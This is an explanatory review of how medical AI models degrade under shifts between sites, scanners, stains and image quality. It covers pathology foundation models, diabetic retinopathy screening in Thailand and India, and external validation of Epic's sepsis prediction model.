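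Camelyon, one of the PathoROB datasets, contains image tiles of lymph-node tissue, with and without metastases, from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch centres. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to group Phikon-v2's embeddings of these tiles by similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups matched the medical centres at 0.46 and the presence of cancer at 0.00. Three of the centres used the same model of scanner, and the embeddings of their tiles formed a single cluster. The other two centres each used a different scanner, and their embeddings formed separate clusters. Much of the apparent difference between hospitals may therefore come from their scanners, though those two centres may also stain their slides differently.

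Kömen and colleagues traced some diagnostic errors to this signature. In one case, a classifier had associated a hospital with healthy tissue and labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal, with high confidence. A hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to a pathologist would not catch such an error. This single example does not show how often such errors occur.

### Two indices on different scales

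PathoROB also has a "robustness index", but the formula is different. It leaves out neighbours that match the tile on both class and centre, and those that match on neither. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS the number with another class from the same centre. Then:

PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

This runs from 0 to 1, whereas R_k has no upper limit. Suppose a tile's 50 nearest neighbours divide up like this:

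| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 22 | 8 (SO) |
| Other class | 18 (OS) | 2 |

For this model, R_50 is (22 + 8)/(22 + 18), or 0.75, and the PathoROB index is 8/(8 + 18), or 0.31. The 22 neighbours that match on both class and centre are in both the numerator and the denominator of R_50, which pulls it towards 1. If there were 37 of them, with 4 neighbours matching on class only and 9 on centre only, R_50 would rise to 0.89 while the PathoROB index stayed at 0.31.

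For any given set of neighbours, the two indices agree on which influence is stronger, because R_k exceeds 1 and the PathoROB index exceeds 0.5 exactly when SO exceeds OS. Their values are on different scales, however, and cannot be compared directly, so Virchow2's R_50 of 1.2 and average PathoROB index of 0.86 do not indicate a decline. The two studies also used different tiles and numbers of neighbours, which is why UNI2-h is below the threshold of 1 in the earlier study, at 0.93, but above the threshold of 0.5 in PathoROB, at 0.76.

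PathoROB leaves out most neighbours, so it scores each model on a different and sometimes small part of the data. For Camelyon, which has 20,400 tiles, it uses only the 11 nearest neighbours of each tile, and most of these don't count because they match the tile on both class and centre. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10–46% of the tiles, depending on the model, had any neighbours among the 11 that counted. The nearest neighbour that counted typically ranked about 149th.

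Grisi and colleagues propose a measure that compares two average distances for every tile, one to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other centres and one to the five nearest tiles of another class from the same centre. It searches as far as necessary to find these tiles. The result is positive when the same-class tiles are closer, which means that tissue class affects the distances more than the laboratory does. The measure ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as the older PathoROB index (rank correlation 0.95), so the older index seems good enough for ranking models.

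The new measure is more useful for finding weak spots because it scores each tile separately. Virchow2 tied for the best median, but 13% of its tiles scored zero or below, compared with 99% for Hibou-L. Grisi and colleagues also tested a model trained on everyday photographs instead of slides. It had a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology models but was worse than all 20 at telling tumour from normal tissue. A high robustness score therefore does not justify choosing a model that recognises cancer poorly.

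### The same slides on five scanners

Tiles from different hospitals come from different patients, so these neighbour counts cannot fully separate the effects of the laboratory from differences between patients. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by scanning the same slides on five scanners from three manufacturers. They used 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each from a different patient. Any difference between the five images of a slide must come from the scanning.

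The team obtained embeddings from 13 pathology foundation models and a network trained on ordinary photographs. They trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict the tumour's grade and three routine markers that guide treatment, then applied the classifiers to all five scans of each Stockholm slide. AUROC stayed largely the same across scanners. But changing the scanner shifted the embeddings, which shifted the predicted probabilities, so calibration depended on the scanner.

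A change of scanner can shift a model's predictions without changing its AUROC. In the simplest case, the new scanner adds the same vector d to every patient's embedding h. A linear classifier with weights w and constant b then gives log-odds of w·h + b on the old scanner and w·h + b + w·d on the new one. Every patient's log-odds move by the same amount, so the patients' ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But if w·d is 1, a predicted probability of 10% becomes 23%, and one of 30% becomes 54%. At a threshold of 50%, the change of scanner alone turns the second patient's result from negative to positive. Real shifts are less uniform than this, but the AUROC barely changes if they are roughly uniform.

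In this example, a hospital that used two scanners would need a separate threshold for each. To discover this, it would have to scan some slides on both machines and compare the probabilities, which takes little work. Measuring the AUROC on each scanner separately would not reveal the problem.

Whether larger models help is less clear. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB. Thiringer and colleagues found that neither a model's size, its age nor the amount of its training data reliably predicted its robustness to a change of scanner. The findings may be compatible, since PathoROB compares whole medical centres, with their different stains and patients, while Thiringer's study changed only the scanner. Models trained on both images and text had an advantage in robustness in both studies, but in Thiringer's they were not among the best at the prediction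 tasks.

### Correcting the colours or the embeddings

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every image to resemble a reference slide. One method matches the average and the spread of the colours. Another uses the physics of dyes. If I₀ is the light entering the slide and I the light that gets through, then in each colour channel:

−log(I/I₀) = (amount of haematoxylin × its colour) + (amount of eosin × its colour)

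Software estimates the colours of the two dyes in the slide, keeps the amount of each dye at every pixel, and replaces the dye colours with those of the reference. A related approach, colour augmentation, trains the model on randomly recoloured copies of slides and leaves new slides unchanged.

Colour normalisation needs no change to the model and works on one slide at a time. However, a slide packed with tumour is bluer than a slide of normal tissue because it contains more nuclei, and a method that matches average colour will remove some of that difference. Normalising colour also does not correct differences in sharpness or compression, so it suits a change of stain better than a change of scanner.

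A hospital may do as well by including some of the variation in the classifier's training data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumour slides that had been deliberately stained and scanned in different ways. Several foundation models gave encouraging results, particularly when the training set included a small number of slides with varied staining. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) offers laboratories a way to test how much staining variation a model can tolerate, by recolouring slides towards stains measured in practice.

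Batch correction works on the embeddings instead of the image. The simplest version averages the embeddings from each centre and subtracts that average from the embedding of every tile the centre supplied. Biologists have long used more elaborate versions to combine measurements from different laboratories. The method can remove any constant shift, whether from the dye or the scanner, without retraining the foundation model. But it requires a collection of slides from a new hospital before it can correct the first one.

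Subtracting each centre's average also assumes that the centres see similar patients. Suppose that along one direction of the embedding, tumour tiles lie at 1 and normal tiles at 0, and that 90% of the tiles from centre A are tumour, against 10% of those from centre B. The subtraction moves A's tumours to 0.1 and B's normal tissue to −0.1, while B's tumours end up at 0.9. It has therefore removed biological differences along with those between laboratories. De Jong and colleagues argued more generally that anyone is unlikely to be able to remove the centre's influence afterwards without bias, because disease and centre are correlated. Still, Kömen and colleagues found that correcting the embeddings of existing models reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it.

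### Fine-tuning on matched scans

The newest approach uses pairs of images of the same tissue under different conditions to change the foundation model itself or a layer placed after it. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) applied this idea while training a classifier for one task. Their contrastive loss, ScanGen, makes the representations of the same specimen on two scanners more similar and those of different specimens on the same scanner less similar. Because the foundation model stayed frozen, a developer would have to repeat this training for each new task.

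*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a more general method, SPECTRA, which alters the foundation model once for use in all tasks. The training images come from PLISM, a public collection in which a Japanese team stained slices of 46 human tissues in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines. Software aligned the 91 resulting images so that each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them. The SPECTRA team trained on images from five of the scanners and ten of the stains and kept the rest for testing.

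At each step the training program picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations. It takes the tile at location i under one combination and compares it with all 900 tiles under the other, one of which shows the same tissue. Write s_ij for the similarity between the embeddings of tile i and candidate j. Leaving aside some extra weights, which made little difference to robustness, the loss for tile i is:

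−log [ exp(s_ii / 0.07) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij / 0.07) ]

The loss is small when the matching tile is much more similar than the other 899 candidates. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the model can't use either to find the match and has to rely on the tissue. Training adjusts only small add-on matrices (adapters), which together have less than 5% as many parameters as the model. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a similar adapter on heavily altered images and also found fewer signs of the source dataset in the embeddings.

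A few months before SPECTRA appeared, Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten foundation models. The models' average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and none of the five Camelyon centres had contributed to the fine-tuning. According to the SPECTRA study, however, their preprint did not give the training objective or the data as of September 2026, so nobody can repeat the procedure or confirm that it uses matched scans. Waiv has released two of the resulting models, which others can test. Five of the ten original models also went through the SPECTRA procedure.

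| Model | PathoROB index before | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of seven models by 0.05 to 0.37. However, the team also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, measuring the index every 50 steps and keeping an early version of each model that scored close to the best so far. The PathoROB results are therefore not an independent test, as the team acknowledges. Choosing among a handful of versions can hardly explain a rise from 0.47 to 0.84, but it could account for part of the smaller gains. It also makes it somewhat unfair to rank these models against others that were not selected this way.

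Other tests were not used in the selection. On PLISM combinations that included an unseen stain or scanner, the fine-tuned models picked the matching tile out of 256 at least 99% of the time when only the scanner differed, up from 75–98%. When the stain differed, they picked it 88–93% of the time, up from 56–83%. The tissues were the ones used in training, so this shows robustness to new stains and scanners but not to new tissue. On 38 tasks of predicting mutations, grades and other properties of whole slides, the average AUROC rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. It was still at most 0.70, which is too low for most clinical uses.

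Filiot and colleagues report a 43% increase in overall performance, but that increase is in a score based on each model's rank among the others. The underlying measurements changed much less. For instance, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

After fine-tuning with SPECTRA, scores on a 32-class dataset drawn from TCGA fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models might have lost an unwanted shortcut. Each contributing site's code in TCGA belongs to a single cancer type, so a model that recognises the site can predict the cancer type from it. Fine-tuning might instead have removed useful biological information. SPECTRA's pairs with different stains come from neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells, so training may teach a model to ignore small but real differences in tissue. The SPECTRA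 team could not tell which explanation is right.

Calibration also worsened for four of SPECTRA's seven models, and for three of them by more than the variation between training runs. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The worst case was UNI2-h on a breast-cancer dataset, where the error rose from 8 to 23 percentage points even though classification improved. That dataset has only 132 test images, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Filiot and colleagues write of "no observed trade-off", but calibration error rose for five of the ten models they tested and fell for the other five. UNI2-h was among those that improved, so fine-tuning does not always damage calibration.

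These calibration figures describe each dataset as a whole and do not compare scanners, so it remains unknown whether fine-tuning prevents the drift in probabilities that Thiringer and colleagues found between scanners. Repeating their experiment with the fine-tuned models would show whether it does.

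## Retinal screening and poor-quality photographs

In eye screening, image quality varies from one patient to the next. A nurse or technician takes each photograph, often in a hurry, and the result depends on the camera, the light in the room and how wide the patient's pupils open. These effects are harder to measure in advance than those of a pathology scanner, which alters every slide in much the same way.

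The photographs show the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage its small blood vessels until they leak or close, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the stage at which abnormal new vessels grow). They also look for macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina. Early treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness, so health services regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and refer those who need a specialist.

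### From the development study to Thailand

In 2016 Gulshan, Peng and colleagues published Google's neural network for grading retinal photographs. They developed it using more than 130,000 images from Indian hospitals and EyePACS, an American collection. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the original results alongside later ones. On photographs of 4,997 American patients, the network originally had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% for disease that needs referral. A lower threshold raised sensitivity to 97.5% and reduced specificity to 93.4%. Results for 874 French patients were similar. According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the resulting product, ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), received the CE mark, a European certificate for medical devices, in 2018.

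According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google's software could in principle answer within ten minutes.

Researchers first tested the model on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. The model detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, but its specificity was slightly lower (96% against 98%). All 25,326 photographs in the analysis were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, so the result did not show what would happen to patients whose photographs were not.

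### What the nurses found

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues spent eight months observing and interviewing nurses who used a retinal screening system in 11 Thai clinics. According to MIT Technology Review, the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some images had blurred or dark areas that could hide signs of disease.

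Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an on-the-spot referral could take so much of their time and money. If those patients differed from the ones who joined, the nurses' advice may also have affected the accuracy results.

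The software ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning. Other nurses had better experiences, including one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and became much faster with the tool.

The researchers responded by keeping the same model but changing what happened after it rejected an image. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists began to review each rejected image with the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary, which made rejections less of a burden on patients.

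### The accuracy study

Alongside this fieldwork, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2022). Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% and 95.5%.

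The system was therefore at least as accurate as the specialists, but these figures don't cover much of what the nurses had complained about. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), a total that includes anyone with disease, poor vision or unreadable photographs. A 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, states that the system rejected 8–39% of images in this study but does not explain the range. If the range is across clinics, the same model was nearly five times as likely to reject a photograph in one clinic as in another.

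In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that some of the claimed benefits remained unproven, such as patients being more likely to attend a referral if they hear about it on the spot. They also doubt that accuracy alone would help much where patients cannot get specialist treatment afterwards.

### Six hundred thousand patients in India

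ARDA has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. To check its performance, Brant and colleagues, who include employees of Google, its sister company Verily and the Aravind eye hospitals, drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter. The final sample had 4,537 photographs, one per patient, taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

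Among gradable photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative disease. It graded four of the 146 patients with such disease as having only moderate disease, which was still enough for a referral, so it would have referred all 146. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. Once macular oedema is included, 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease would not have been referred. The team also excluded photographs on which the three doctors could not agree. These were probably harder to grade than average, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat too high.

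The system rejected 947 of the 4,537 photographs (20.9%), while the doctors considered 596 (13.1%) ungradable. The system therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that the doctors considered gradable. It also rejected more photographs than it graded as moderate or worse (674).

Some patients still got a result after a photograph was rejected, because staff could take up to three of each eye. If all three failed, staff widened the pupils with eye drops and tried again. Patients whose photographs still failed went to a specialist. The rejection rate was 32.5% for people over 60 and 14.9% for everyone else. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that do not open fully.

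### What a quality gate trades away

The system's quality gate scores how readable each photograph is and sends only those above a threshold to the model that grades disease. The aim is to avoid a diagnosis where the model is likely to be wrong. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but leaves more patients without an answer. Brant and colleagues say that their threshold favours the accuracy of the disease model and that an institution could choose a different one.

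Suppose that 1,000 patients each have one photograph, and a clinic can choose between a lenient gate and a strict one.

| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs graded | 950 | 790 |
| Correct results | 874 | 766 |
| Wrong results | 76 | 24 |
| No result | 50 | 210 |
| Accuracy on graded photographs | 92% | 97% |
| Patients with a correct result | 87% | 77% |

The strict gate raises accuracy from 92% to 97%, yet 108 fewer patients receive a correct result. In general:

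share of patients with a correct result = share graded × accuracy on graded photographs

A developer who publishes only the accuracy can improve it simply by rejecting more photographs. The rejection rate has to appear beside it.

The strict gate in this example is reasonably good at picking out photographs the model would misread. The model would have misread 52 of the 160 extra photographs the gate rejects, or about a third, compared with 3% of those the gate keeps. Rejecting the 160 photographs prevents 52 wrong results but leaves 160 missing ones, so the gate does more good than harm only if a wrong result is, on average, more than about three times as bad as a missing one.

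Missing proliferative disease is certainly worse than rejecting a photograph, because the patient may go blind. But if every rejection leads to a hospital visit, a false alarm is no worse for the patient than a rejection, and a strict quality gate benefits only those whose disease the model would have missed. The Thai team's change of protocol made a missing result less harmful, which made a strict gate easier to justify. This was probably better than lowering the quality threshold, which would have produced more wrong answers.

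*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial systems in England. It counted an unreadable image as a positive result, because a person would have to look at it. This makes rejections harder to hide, since a system that rejected every photograph would have perfect sensitivity but would flag every healthy patient. Among people without visible retinopathy, the share flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across the systems. This share measures the work left for human graders well, but it does not show whether a system rejects usable photographs or wrongly detects disease. The researchers invited 25 systems, including Google's, which did not take part.

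Gates also accept photographs that they should reject. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a Zeiss product trained on photographs of dilated eyes. In a house-to-house survey in India, field workers with little training used it with a handheld camera and no dilating drops. The gate accepted 91% of the gradable images but also about 35% of the ungradable ones. The system flagged 63% of the eyes that needed referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged for referral needed it.

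### Simulating bad photographs

A corruption benchmark adds faults to clear images with known labels, so any loss of accuracy must come from the faults. Photographs that a clinic has rejected cannot be used to measure this effect, because there may be no clear photograph of the same eye for comparison.

Most of the faults are simple operations on pixels. For noise, a program adds a random number to every pixel. For blur, it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. For brightness and contrast, it changes each pixel value x to ax + b, with the same a and b across the image. Severity is the size of the change, such as the spread of the random numbers or the width of the averaged area.

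MedMNIST-C applies faults of this kind to MedMNIST, a group of lightweight public datasets covering many types of medical image. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2026) introduced MediMeta-C, which extends the approach to further datasets, and used both benchmarks to test five models trained on images and text. The models' performance worsened severely in all five types of imaging studied.

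Such a benchmark produces a score for every fault at every severity, and researchers usually reduce these to one number. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four small networks on seven MedMNIST datasets, none of them retinal photographs. They used five faults: noise, blur, altered brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, and cutout, which blanks out part of the image. Each had three severities, so the summary score for a network on one dataset was a simple average over 15 conditions:

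corruption mean = (1/15) Σ (score for each fault at each severity)

They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They then ranked the four networks on each dataset and averaged each network's ranks over the seven datasets.

Each step discards information. A rank does not show how much better one network scored than another. The average over faults gives each fault the same weight, however common it is. A model that scores 0.90 on four faults and 0.40 on blur has the same average, 0.80, as one that scores 0.80 on all five. In a clinic where most bad photographs are blurred, the second model would be far better. A clinic that knew how often each fault occurred could weight the scores accordingly.

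Another common summary is retention, the score on corrupted images divided by the score on clean images. In this study, a network called ABMIL retained 96% of its clean performance and ZACH-ViT retained 92%, but ABMIL started from a lower score on most datasets. Higher retention alone is not a reason to prefer a network. A network that falls from 0.60 to 0.58 retains more than one that falls from 0.80 to 0.74, but the second still scores higher on corrupted images.

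The corruption test added little to the choice between these networks. ZACH-ViT had the best average rank (1.57) on both clean and corrupted images, and TransMIL came second on both. The study is weak evidence about whether clean and corrupted rankings agree more generally, because it used only 50 training images per class and some differences between the best networks were very small.

### The chance that a random fault matters

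A benchmark with three severities tests only three points on a continuous scale. Probabilistic robustness instead treats the fault as random and asks how often the model still gives the right answer. For an image x with correct label y, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it as:

R(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

Here f is the model and δ is a random perturbation no larger than γ. A researcher can estimate R by randomly altering the image many times and calculating the fraction of copies the model classifies correctly. If it classifies 950 of 1,000 copies correctly, the estimate is 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.007. Zhang and colleagues also describe R as the chance that the prediction stays unchanged, but the two definitions are equivalent only if the model classified the original image correctly.

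This differs from worst-case robustness, which asks whether any perturbation within the limit can cause an error.

Zhang and colleagues measured R for two widely used networks on PathMNIST, a MedMNIST dataset of colon tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Random fault | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
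| Brightness (two directions) | 62.8% and 76.8% | 67.9% and 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

ResNet-50 was more accurate on the unaltered images but not consistently more robust. Blur harmed performance more than colour changes did, but that comparison depends on how strong each alteration was, since a heavy blur will do more harm than a faint colour change in almost any model.

The same dependence affects the meaning of R. Suppose a model fails exactly when blur exceeds 3 on some scale. If the researcher draws blur strengths evenly from 0 to 4, R is 0.75. In a clinic where blur never exceeds 2, R would be 1. R therefore depends on both the model and the assumed distribution of faults, and it predicts performance in a clinic only if that distribution resembles the clinic's.

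An average R can also conceal how much images differ. An average of 66% could mean that each image has a 66% chance of surviving a random fault, or that 66% of images always survive and the rest never do. Retaking the photograph may well correct an error in the first case, but would not in the second. Reporting how R varies between images would distinguish the two.

### Training on simulated faults

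The same operations can help to train a model. At each step, the program applies a random fault to an image but keeps the original label. Training then minimises the average loss over the faults as well as over the patients:

(1/n) Σ (average over random faults c of L(yᵢ, f(c(xᵢ))))

A model trained this way cannot rely entirely on fine detail that blur would remove, and it learns what signs of disease look like when blurred. Randomly recolouring pathology slides applies the same idea to stains.

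The method fails when a fault removes the visible signs of disease. The earliest sign of retinopathy is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, only a few pixels wide, and a strong blur can erase it. If the photograph is still labelled "mild retinopathy", the model can at best guess from how common the disease is, or from something else in the image, such as signs of the patient's age. A developer therefore has to keep the faults mild enough for a doctor to recognise the disease, and the system still needs a check that rejects worse photographs.

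A developer can also train a model on real poor-quality photographs. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on images of 16,247 eyes, which field workers at 20 Indian sites took with handheld cameras and without eye drops. It had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0% for disease that needed referral, far better than the Zeiss product in similar conditions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new model was cross-validated on held-out patients from the same sites, while the Zeiss product hadn't been trained on such photographs. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that training on field photographs helps, though it doesn't show whether simulated faults would have helped as much.

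### Does simulated blur predict performance in a clinic?

Results on artificially degraded images may well not carry over to real poor-quality photographs. Real faults tend to occur together, whereas a benchmark typically adds one at a time. A cloudy lens, for example, scatters light, which both reduces contrast and hides detail. Real faults also depend on the patient. In India, the system rejected photographs of people over 60 more than twice as often as those of younger people, whereas a benchmark blurs images regardless of age. If haze is associated with age and age with disease, a model could learn to treat haze as a sign of disease, and adding blur at random would not reveal this.

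In a clinic, nurses retake poor photographs and the quality gate blocks many of those that remain, all before the disease model gives its answer. A very poor score on badly blurred images may not matter if the model will never have to grade them. If the gate rejects four photographs in ten, the model may be of little use even with an excellent score.

The simulations are still useful because they isolate the effect of one fault, which is hard to do in a clinic, and they cost almost nothing to run. If a model fails under a blur that a doctor would barely notice, that weakness is worth correcting before any patient is involved. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model will work in a clinic. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero acknowledge that they did not measure clinical performance, and Zhang and colleagues also used only altered versions of a public dataset. A model that does well on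 either test is worth taking to a silent trial or a prospective study, which is still needed.

Researchers could test the objection directly using the Indian programme's routine. When every photograph of a patient's eyes fails, staff widen the pupils with drops and take new ones, which can produce a poor and a clear photograph of the same eye from one visit. Researchers could switch off the gate, run several models on the poor photographs, and take the correct diagnosis from the clear ones. They could then add simulated faults to the clear photographs and run the models again. If the models that performed best with the simulated faults also performed best with the real ones, that would be some evidence that the benchmark is reliable, at least for eyes that respond to the drops.

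## Sepsis prediction from health records

Unlike a photograph or a slide, a hospital's electronic health record consists mostly of entries that exist only because someone ordered a test, gave a drug or wrote something down. A model that uses the record therefore receives information about what the staff did as well as about the patient. Sepsis alerts are the best-studied example. Sepsis accounts for about a third of deaths in American hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment improves a patient's chance of survival, so hospitals want the earliest possible warning.

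### What a record-based model receives

Sepsis prediction models usually use diagnosis codes, laboratory values, vital signs such as heart rate and temperature, and orders for tests and drugs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the current sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that sells health record software, also uses nurses' assessments, procedures and the patient's previous use of the hospital.

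All of these reflect how a hospital works. Staff choose diagnosis codes partly for billing, and *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* notes that recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose because hospitals were paid differently for it than for other causes of death. The meaning of a laboratory value can also change. When a laboratory adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, a detectable level no longer implies what it did before.

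The gaps in the record carry information too. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used hourly data on 181 laboratory tests and vital signs from intensive-care patients in Boston. More than 90% of the values were missing, because staff don't run every test on every patient every hour. Most models need a number in every position, so the team filled each gap with the last known value. For each measurement, they also added one number for whether staff had taken it that hour and another for how long ago they had last taken it. The model then receives 543 numbers per hour, two-thirds of which describe when staff took measurements.

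Those extra numbers can predict an outcome whatever the test results are, much as the timing of laboratory orders did in a study by Agniel and colleagues. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors often measure it because they suspect sepsis, so a model can learn to associate a lactate test with higher risk even if the result is normal.

### The external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model

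Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to give the log-odds of sepsis. It updates a score from 0 to 100 throughout a patient's stay. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of the data used to develop it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

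At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model, which caught 33%, did better than chance, though not by much. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases.

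Epic also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. This is a better argument, because alerts are meant to help these patients. But only one in 38 hospital stays with an alert involved such a patient, so the benefit depends on how quickly staff can check alerts and whether they still take them seriously after dozens of false ones.

An alert with modest accuracy can still be useful. In a trial cited by Epic (2021), patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes with Epic's early warning system. According to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the trial ended early so that the alerts could be turned on for every patient there, and Epic's nursing director gave much of the credit to teamwork among MetroHealth's staff. A hospital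 that installed the software without that teamwork might not see the same benefit.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was defined, rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The two groups therefore disagreed about which patients had sepsis and when it began.

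Still, the model also did poorly elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies, with very large differences between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of hospitals in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

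### Testing only the predictions made before doctors acted

A sepsis alert is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how well the original Epic model predicted sepsis before anyone appeared to suspect it. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They counted doctors as having begun to act at the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

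For each stay, they took the highest score the model had given up to a cut-off point, and then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before doctors acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

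In the last row, about 5% of the patients the model flagged developed sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients, so an alert carried no information.

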